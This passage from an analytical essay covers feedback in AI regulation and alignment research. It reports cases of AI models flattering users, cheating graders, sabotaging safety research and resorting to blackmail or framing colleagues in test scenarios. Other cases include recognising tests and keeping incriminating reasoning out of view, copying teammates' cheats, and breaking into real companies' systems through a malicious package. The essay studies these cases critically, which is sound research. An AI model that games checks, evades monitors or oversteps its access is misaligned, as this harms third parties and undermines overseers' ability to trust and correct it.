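Some delays would remain even if a government saw everything. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI regulation acts on a complex adaptive system, in which companies and users change their behaviour in response to each rule. Harm may shift to areas the regulator isn't monitoring, and the most important effects may appear long after the rule is introduced. Companies may also learn to satisfy the rule's categories without becoming safer, in which case compliance can rise without reducing harm.

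Paz presents an argument without data, but some examples fit it. Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay just within the 2022 limits. Under Local Law 144, an employer can avoid the audit by giving a tool's score slightly less weight, without changing the tool.

The argument also makes it easy to explain away any result. If measured harm falls, someone can claim that it has moved elsewhere, and if nothing changes, they can claim that the effect has yet to arrive. To make the claim testable, people would have to say in advance where the harm will move and by when. A critic of Local Law 144 might predict that employers will switch to tools that summarise applications without scoring them, which researchers could check within a year or two. Regulation can also reduce harm instead of just moving it, as the long record of success with air pollution and aviation safety shows.

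### Is slow rule-making safer?

Making rules slowly has some advantages when nobody can foresee their effects. Companies and citizens have time to point out mistakes, and changes in the technology may show that a proposed rule is useless. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act within a year, the act would have come into force before ChatGPT was released and without its duties for general-purpose models. Legislators could have added these duties later, but the first version might have been hard to change once companies and authorities had organised themselves around it.

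The United States put the export controls into effect within weeks and asked for public comments only afterwards. An earlier comment period might have revealed the problem with connection speeds, but it would also have given Chinese companies more time to stockpile chips, which is a good reason not to announce such a rule early.

But slow rule-making does not reliably produce clear rules. New York took more than three years and two rounds of comments to get from a bill to enforcement, yet employers still largely decide for themselves what the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the law's definition of a hiring tool. The extra time gave companies a chance to narrow the law as well as giving people a chance to find mistakes in it.

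## Which effects of alignment techniques appeared only later or were misread at first?

Alignment researchers get results much faster than regulators do, but developers have still released models with faults that their tests missed, and researchers have mistaken a harmful training method for a harmless one. In most of these cases, the fault already existed when the good results came in, but nobody had run a test that could detect it.

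### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. It scores the model's answers using several reward signals, some of which reflect what people like, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. By 2023, researchers had documented that models trained on human approval tend to agree with whoever is talking to them (Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

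In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Early feedback on the update was mostly good, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. It gave the good results more weight than the few testers' unease and released the update.

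OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The trial with users was a poor check on flattery because it measured something close to what OpenAI had trained the model to do. One of its measures was the thumbs-up button, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering.

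OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Some of the harm may have been slow to appear, since someone might enjoy the flattery at first and only months later regret a decision it encouraged. But OpenAI recognised the problem within two days, without needing to wait for such delayed harm to appear.

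It is less clear which change caused the flattery. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data had probably increased flattery further. Memory seemed to increase flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. To fully separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions, one for each combination. Testing each change alone would cover only four of these, including the original model, and would miss any harm that arises only when changes are combined.

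OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' judgment, even when the metrics look good. Doing so would have been the right decision in April 2025. Whether it is a good general rule depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes that figure.

### Learning to cheat

Developers often train models on automatically graded programming tasks. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It produces bad code and, worse, could change how the model behaves in other situations.

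OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found problems in a cheating model that its main test of misalignment had missed. The paper compared two copies of a small reasoning model. The copy trained with a lax grader was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the copy trained with a strict grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main test, which would have been reassuring on its own. The researchers suspected that the test was missing subtler problems, so they ran other tests. The cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and more likely to remove safety checks to improve performance.

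Five months later, in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported much broader effects. Models that had learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the basic finding with Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with tests they had altered so that correct programs would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat soon did so nearly every time.

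Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment. In one scenario, the model learns that a new monitoring system will be able to detect misaligned AI and has information it could use as blackmail to stop the system. In another, it works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs, clearly higher than models that had not learned to cheat.

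The remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. This is plausibly because cheating teaches a model to act like an AI that breaks rules only when cheating is against the rules.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The early feedback looked excellent because the model spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models with no protection. A laboratory that judged this remedy by questioning the model would have adopted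 something harmful.

Later work also found that inoculation prompting can leave a model misaligned in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that explained the wrong answers. The model behaved well under ordinary conditions, but when the same instruction reappeared, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time. The rate was 21.6% if the wrong answers in its training had come from another model.

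In early 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the same code for stated educational purposes seemed fine. More than a year later, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and added classroom wording to the test questions. Misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. With GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, the rate was only 0.3%, so the earlier conclusion may have been nearly right for that model.

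The same problem appears in a much larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated cyber tests, the model escaped from its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. Yet it seemed aligned in tests that had no obvious grader, so an evaluator who used only those tests would have passed it.

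These results may not fully apply to ordinary training. The researchers chose tasks with flaws and sometimes told the models how to exploit them, so a developer who removes most flaws may see a weaker effect. OpenAI's 0% and Anthropic's later result could differ because of the models, the training or the tests, and comparing the two papers doesn't show which. The remedy is also uncertain, since another group that repeated Anthropic's experiment found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

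### Good behaviour by models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well when it knows someone is testing it may behave well everywhere, or only when it thinks someone is checking.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in about 2% of them and has a 13% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a clean record is fairly good evidence against this kind of model. If it recognises 99% of tests, the chance rises to 82%, and a clean record is almost no evidence. These invented figures show why a small improvement in recognising tests can make a previously useful evaluation uninformative.

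Bad behaviour in a test can be ambiguous too. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog point out that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and try to pass it, but fail because it wrongly concludes that the tester wants it to follow every instruction. By the end of one training run, the model's reasoning about tests and what testers wanted was so elaborate that the researchers had trouble telling whether it thought it was being tested.

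Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected real results. Developers now discuss this awareness in their system cards, the safety-testing reports they publish with new models. Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model often recognised tests and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore underestimates how often it recognises a test.

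OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. The drop in flags may mean that Astra behaves better, that its misbehaviour is harder to see, or both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned, but six days after publishing the card it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

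METR (2026) had raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers need to know that further training makes a model better behaved, not just better at evading monitors. METR argued that ordinary pre-release tests can't establish this, because it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### When the simulation was real

In 2026, some Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. They were doing cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a secret. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, they broke into the systems of real organisations.

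In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in its automated tests. On 30 July, the company disclosed the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that point, it considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation.

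Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident in which Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence as coming from real systems in only 1% of its actions. Six weeks later, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45% of them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

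The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but this is less encouraging than it seems because the model carried on in most replays.

The fourth incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August. A record of what the model had done already existed, but nobody had read it because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

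Several explanations of Mythos 5's behaviour remain. It may have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, since much of its training took place in simulated environments. Anthropic found no evidence that it was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning. It may also have tended to continue what it was already doing. When researchers reminded it to stay within the task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Cheating learned in training may also explain the behaviour. In a simplified simulation of a different incident, a Claude model trained to cheat attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did so.

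The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

One training decision probably contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy, so it left them out of the other version. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. This resembles the preference for quick returns in the experiments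 on delayed feedback, since staff could notice a lazy model within hours. At the time, however, Anthropic had little evidence that the tasks did any good.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true this time. The newer models seem to behave better, but a simulation can't fully show how they would act on a real network.

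### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers usually test agents one at a time, but many companies now use teams of agents that read and reuse one another's work. Vaid tested whether this difference matters by giving agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

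The first result looked good, as only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then kept the same model and rule against cheating but let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% after an identical warning when the record had already accepted it.

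Vaid put one cheating agent into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the agents copied the cheat, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Agents may copy the accepted cheat because it suggests that the group permits cheating, or because it shows them code that works. Both probably matter. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. This supports the first explanation, but most agents still copied code they knew an auditor had rejected.

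A standard test of single agents would have missed most of this, but telling the agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests would have exposed some of it. When Vaid told lone agents this, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent cheat. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unclear how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

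### Late effects and unmeasured effects

Most of the effects in these four cases were unmeasured, meaning that a suitable test could have revealed them at the time but nobody ran one. An effect is late if no test could have revealed it then.

| Effect | When people could have found it | When they did | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | Before its release on 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | At least 3 days |
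| Misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on "educational" insecure code | April 2025, when GPT-4.1 came out | April 2026 | About a year |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence | 30 July 2026 at the latest | September 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

Of these effects, only the flattery came to light within days, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and many of them could see the problem in an ordinary conversation. Few users would stumble on the wording that brings out misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, so waiting longer does not reveal that kind of fault unless somebody looks for it.

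Some of the effects also took time to appear in full. Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions but did not publish its package until about action 1,400, so a short test would have ended long before the most serious behavior. Anthropic is now adding tests that last for thousands of turns. If flattering chatbots make people dependent on them, the dependence may take months to show, however good the tests are.

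The table does not show that late effects are rare, because it can include only effects researchers have already found. A flaw that appears only in models nobody has built yet could not be in it.

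## Can results on today's models guide work on stronger ones?

An alignment researcher who wants to know how a technique will work on a future model can only test it on models that exist now. Some researchers consider such tests a good guide, as tests are in most of engineering. Others think a good result today is weak evidence about the systems that matter most and could make people overconfident. The two groups disagree mainly about whether people will find out in time that a technique doesn't work.

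### Four reasons a good result can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. Crash tests are a good guide to real crashes. If engineers miss a fault, a few people may have accidents before the company recalls the car. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Karnofsky gives four reasons why testing an AI system may not work this way.

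The *Lance Armstrong problem* is that a model may seem honest because it has become good at hiding its dishonesty. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many rivals were caught doping, and investigators exposed his own doping only years later. Suppose a monitor catches a model deceiving people in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, and in only 10 after new training. If the monitor caught half of the deception both times, the true number fell from 40 to 20. But the true number may still be 40, if the monitor now catches only a quarter. OpenAI faced this ambiguity when GPT-6 Astra received half as many flags as its predecessor. Researchers can add known examples of deception to the tasks the monitor reviews and count how many it catches, but a capable model's own deceptions may be harder to spot.

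The *King Lear problem* is that a model may behave well only while people can still retrain it or shut it down. Lear gave his kingdom to two daughters who seemed loving until they had power. In an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which turned on their emissions controls during laboratory tests and released up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could test the cars on the road, but the equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real chance to take control, which nobody should do.

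The *lab mice problem* is that today's models may lack the abilities researchers most need to study, so the work resembles developing human medicine using only mice. The *first contact problem* is that nobody knows what systems far more capable than people would be like, and methods that work on human-level AI might fail on them without anyone noticing.

The lab mice problem has shrunk since 2022. Few models then seemed to deceive their supervisors, and Karnofsky wasn't sure one could be trained to do so. Researchers can now study models that cheat, recognise tests and keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, and worried more that companies would be using such models everywhere before anyone had studied them properly. The Lance Armstrong problem has grown, because models capable enough to be worth studying are also better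 at misleading the people who study them.

The King Lear problem arises only if a model has aims it would pursue when nobody could stop it, and whether models have such aims remains uncertain. A model without them has no reason to wait for an opportunity, so its good behaviour under supervision would be better evidence of how it would behave unsupervised. Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 break-ins described recklessness and found no sign of a model waiting for an opportunity. That is mildly reassuring about current models, although a model that was waiting would try to hide it.

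### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually develop technology through iterative design, in which they build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI, people will probably solve the problems as they appear. He concludes that most of the danger lies in cases where iterative design fails, and that alignment researchers should concentrate on those. It might fail because AI improves too suddenly to allow a second attempt, because a model hides its faults, or because people don't know what to look for. Fixing only the visible faults can make matters worse if it leaves the ones that are hardest to see.

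Most of the danger plausibly lies in the cases where trial and error fails. Suppose trial and error has an 80% chance of working, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 10.8%, and about 93% of it comes from the cases where trial and error fails.

It doesn't follow that researchers should work mainly on those cases. If they could halve the risk where trial and error works, but reduce it by only 1% where it fails, working on the easier cases would prevent four times as much risk. Wentworth's advice also depends on people being able to make real progress on a problem when they can't test their solutions.

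### The case for ordinary experiments

Many alignment researchers doubt that premise. They argue that much of their work is ordinary empirical science with usable feedback, and that people who work without it have a poor record.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how far results on today's models can guide work on stronger ones. He asks whether AI systems could do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, because making superintelligent AI safe may take a huge amount of work and human researchers are slow and scarce. The answer depends partly on how people would check the AI systems' work.

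Researchers can check some results by experiment, such as a claim that a training method makes a model cheat less, and others by formal proof. A computer can verify every step of a proof that an algorithm has some property, but the proof applies to a real system only if its assumptions do. Experiments and proofs don't help much with the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research. For example, arguing about it is the only way to check whether a plan for gradually handing safety research over to AI systems is sound.

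This division is about how people check the work and has little to do with how much hard thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because others could test its predictions.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people are fairly good at telling good work from bad. They have a worse record in philosophy and in predicting the far future. A philosopher may defend a wrong theory for a whole career and pass it on to students, because there isn't the growing pile of contrary data that a biologist would have to explain away. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a first AI alignment researcher without a major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. But Carlsmith expects superintelligent systems to bring new difficulties,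 because they would be better at interfering with the evidence.

Experiments also depend on conceptual work. Suppose one laboratory finds that a chemical signal in the brain takes one millisecond to be reabsorbed, and another finds that it takes ten. Repeating both experiments will only confirm both numbers. Someone has to realise that the first laboratory is timing something else, such as how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two nerve cells. Similarly, a test that seems to measure a model's honesty may really measure how well the model recognises tests. An experiment can confirm such an idea once somebody has it, but no experiment can easily confirm an AI reviewer's report that a paper overlooks nothing important.

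Results on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. This is a good reason not to rely on experiments alone, but it doesn't make research without experiments any more reliable. Researchers thought of a new test, ran it, and discovered that training on "educational" insecure code could leave a model misaligned. The effect was much stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o, which also shows how a result can fail to carry over.

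### Results that are unsafe to check

Alignment research might be at a disadvantage even if most of it is ordinary science. Griffin, who wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares it with capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers, whether people or AI systems, improve by trying things and seeing what happens.
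2. In capability research, they can measure something close to what they want, such as benchmark scores or profits, and the measuring itself is fairly safe.
3. In alignment research, the most direct test is to run a superintelligent system and see whether it is safe. If it isn't, nobody may get a second try.
4. Safer tests, such as asking experts whether the research looks good, may favour research that looks good but is wrong.

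Griffin concludes that AI systems may speed up capability research more than alignment research, in which case people could fail to align AI in time even though the problem was solvable. In alignment, as in medicine, safer tests may be less informative. Testing a drug in a dish is safe but may not predict what it does to a patient, while giving it to a patient is a direct test that could kill them. Drug developers have many intermediate tests, but Griffin doubts that alignment researchers have good equivalents.

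One reply is that researchers only have to align the next model well enough for it to help align the one after, so nobody has to check a superintelligent system today. Suppose a technique has a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation of models to the next. If a laboratory tests it once and then relies on it for ten generations, the chance that it still works at the end is only about 60%. A laboratory that tests it on every generation relies on it for only one generation at a time and can replace it when it fails. This works as long as the laboratory notices the failure and can recover from it, so the King Lear problem remains.

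Carlsmith offers another reason for hope. Companies also need to judge the work AI systems do in capability research, biology and engineering, so they will spend a lot of money learning how, and alignment researchers can use the same methods. These methods help least with conceptual research, which few companies need.

The difference Griffin describes would still exist even if capability tests were unsafe. The 2026 break-ins happened while developers were testing how well models could hack, but the victims could recover and the developers could go on testing.

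Griffin thinks the central question is whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. One possible task is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether someone else can find it.

### Should alignment auditing have a score?

An alignment audit searches a model for unwanted behaviour or goals. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes judging auditing tools by how much they raise an AI agent's success rate at finding known flaws in models. Researchers have the agent audit the models with and without a given tool, then compare how often it finds the flaw.

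Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, envies fields that already have such scores. People who design neural networks can measure how well a network predicts text, and they largely agree that a better score is an improvement. Alignment researchers have nothing similar, so they can't easily tell which research directions are succeeding. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and researchers defer to a few prominent people who disagree with one another. For many projects, the only clear feedback is how well others receive the finished paper.

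Planting the flaws lets researchers count how many an auditor misses. If an auditor finds ten real flaws in an ordinary model, nobody knows how many more the model has.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Marks's post that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, and that researchers can't use numbers to compare these with the old ways. He also thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers have pursued higher scores instead of trying to explain how AI systems think. If he is right, copying their methods would lead alignment researchers away from what they most need to do.

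Marks replied that people can demonstrate a real insight by solving a problem nobody else can. Physicists did this in 1945 with an explosion far larger, for its weight, than anyone had thought possible. Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. A biologist before Darwin could have listed the open questions of the day, but not the ones that evolution would answer.

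Both agree that a bad metric is worse than none, but they disagree mainly about whether anyone can yet design a good one. Marks admitted in 2025 that researchers had only one high-quality test for open-ended audits, and that Anthropic had used it both to develop its auditing agents and to evaluate them. Marks also warned that tools might become good at finding planted flaws but do much worse on natural ones, and suggested, as a partial remedy, auditing models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o.

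More tests have become available since then. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, released 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026) with hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. With 56 models, a tool is less likely to do well by luck, but people planted every one of these behaviours. A flaw that nobody planted may be hidden in a way that no designer has thought of, so an auditor who finds all the planted flaws could still miss it.

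Marks is more persuasive about comparing existing tools, because without a common test researchers would still compare them, using evidence each inventor had chosen. Ngo's warning applies more to deciding what the whole field should work on. A researcher with an odd new theory of how models form goals may go years without producing anything an auditing agent can use, and would score zero during that time.

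### Two readings of a change at Anthropic

Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all of a network's pieces, and Anthropic's interpretability team long had a similar aim. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

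According to Lindsey, the team has had difficulty fully explaining a model's mechanisms. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language, which Anthropic does by training Claude to describe its own internal states. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Lindsey also thinks the need for these tools has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted in incidents such as the break-ins.

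The change could be a sensible correction after years of evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar one in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, explains that the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now validates its work on measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests.

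Interpretability researchers also had reason to distrust their earlier successes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have not learned anything. (The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent responses to photographs of people.) Researchers who use such methods need an outside check, such as a practical task. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, adds that interpretability methods have explained a lot about models but rarely led to action.

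The change could also reflect the pull towards quick returns seen in the experiments on delayed feedback. An 18-month limit excludes a five-year project whatever its merits, and a slow project can look much like a failed one after three years.

There is some evidence that the field lost hope too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, now believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in that network's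 last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99% of them.

If this holds for the largest language models, researchers may be much closer to fully understanding them than most had assumed. But *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that anyone can explain less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

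Lindsey's reasons are better arguments for doing more short-term work than for doing less long-term work. Unwritten reasoning and real incidents show that Anthropic needs good monitors soon, but they are not evidence that a full understanding is out of reach. DeepMind's similar decision is weaker support than it seems, because researchers in such a small field read the same papers and influence one another. Anthropic's team still lists basic research on how models think and generalise among its priorities, though.

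The team may also expect to have less time. If dangerous systems are two years away, a five-year project will finish too late even if it succeeds. An outsider cannot tell whether the team is responding sensibly to a shorter deadline or is being impatient.

The change was probably a correction if the long-term programme had missed milestones that the team set in advance, or if simple tools beat complicated ones at finding the same known faults. New monitors that kept working on later models would also suggest a correction. Quick returns would better explain the change if the team cut projects that were still on schedule, or if it has to rebuild its monitors for every new model.

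A team that drops a line of research stops learning whether it would have worked, as in the hot stove effect. The most informative evidence may therefore come from groups that still study whole networks, such as Goodfire.

### What each side should expect to see

These positions lead people to expect different things over the next few generations of models.

| Position | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
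|---|---|---|
| Good results on today's models often mislead (Karnofsky, Wentworth) | Techniques that pass every test on one model fail on later ones, in ways that surprise their developers | Researchers correctly predict, several times in a row, which techniques will carry over |
| Ordinary experiments can guide most of the work | Serious faults appear first in mild forms, and fixes still work on the next model | A serious failure comes without any milder warning |
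| Alignment results are less safe to check than capability results (Griffin) | AI systems speed up capability research more, and the gap widens | Safe alignment tests accurately predict how later models behave in real use |
| Auditing scores measure real progress (Marks) | Tools that find planted flaws also find natural ones before release | Scores rise while users keep finding faults that auditors missed |
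| Early scores aim the field at the wrong target (Ngo) | The most useful ideas come from work that would have scored badly at first | Work aimed at raising scores produces new explanations of why models become misaligned |

Pessimists and optimists could each explain away a result that counts against their view. If a technique works on the next model, a pessimist can reply that the model wasn't capable enough to be a real test. If it fails, an optimist can reply that the developers found and fixed the fault, so trial and error is working. A pessimist could avoid this by naming in advance the ability at which they expect a technique to stop working, such as telling tests from real use 99% of the time. An optimist could say how serious a failure would have to be, and how long it would have to go unnoticed, before they stopped trusting trial and error.

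## Does practising on simulations help?

A regulator who waits five years for feedback on each attempt gets two attempts in a decade, but in a simulation could make twenty in a day and see how each turned out. This is useful only if people learn from the simulation and what they learn applies outside it. Researchers have tested the first condition much more thoroughly than the second.

### Practice in the beer game

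Fu and Gonzalez (2006), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 20 people play the Beer Distribution Game 20 times each. Everyone played the distributor, while a computer played the other three roles and passed on the orders it received. The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth.

Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. In the last game they mentioned the supply line about three times as often as in the first, and talked about the weeks ahead 14 times as often. So they seem to have largely overcome the error Sterman found. A second group of 20 saw only the figures that mattered for their decision. Their first game cost just $218, but by about the tenth game the two groups' costs were level.

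But customer demand followed the same pattern in every game. It doubled, fell twice and partly recovered, and only the timing changed, by up to two weeks. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing what was about to happen, and regulators can't repeat the same events 20 times to gain that knowledge.

The computer players also never placed panic orders. In *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, Wu and Katok (2005) studied 192 people in teams of four. Some first practised for 20 simulated weeks in their own role, some practised running the whole chain, and some had no practice. Everyone then had ten minutes to think about strategy, either alone or with their team, before the real game. The table shows how much a player's weekly orders typically varied (the median standard deviation, in cases). Lower numbers mean steadier orders.

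| Practice | Thinking alone | Discussing with the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| In the player's own role | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| Running the whole chain | 2.77 | 1.75 |

Neither practice nor discussion alone made a detectable difference. Teams that practised running the whole chain and then talked did clearly better than teams that did neither, but their orders still usually became more variable from one link of the chain to the next.

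Judging by the players' comments, practice alone seems to have failed because many who had run the whole chain gave up on steady orders when a teammate sent a huge order or no beer arrived, even though they understood that steady orders would help everyone. An official who trains alone could have the same trouble, which is a reason for regulators and companies to practise together.

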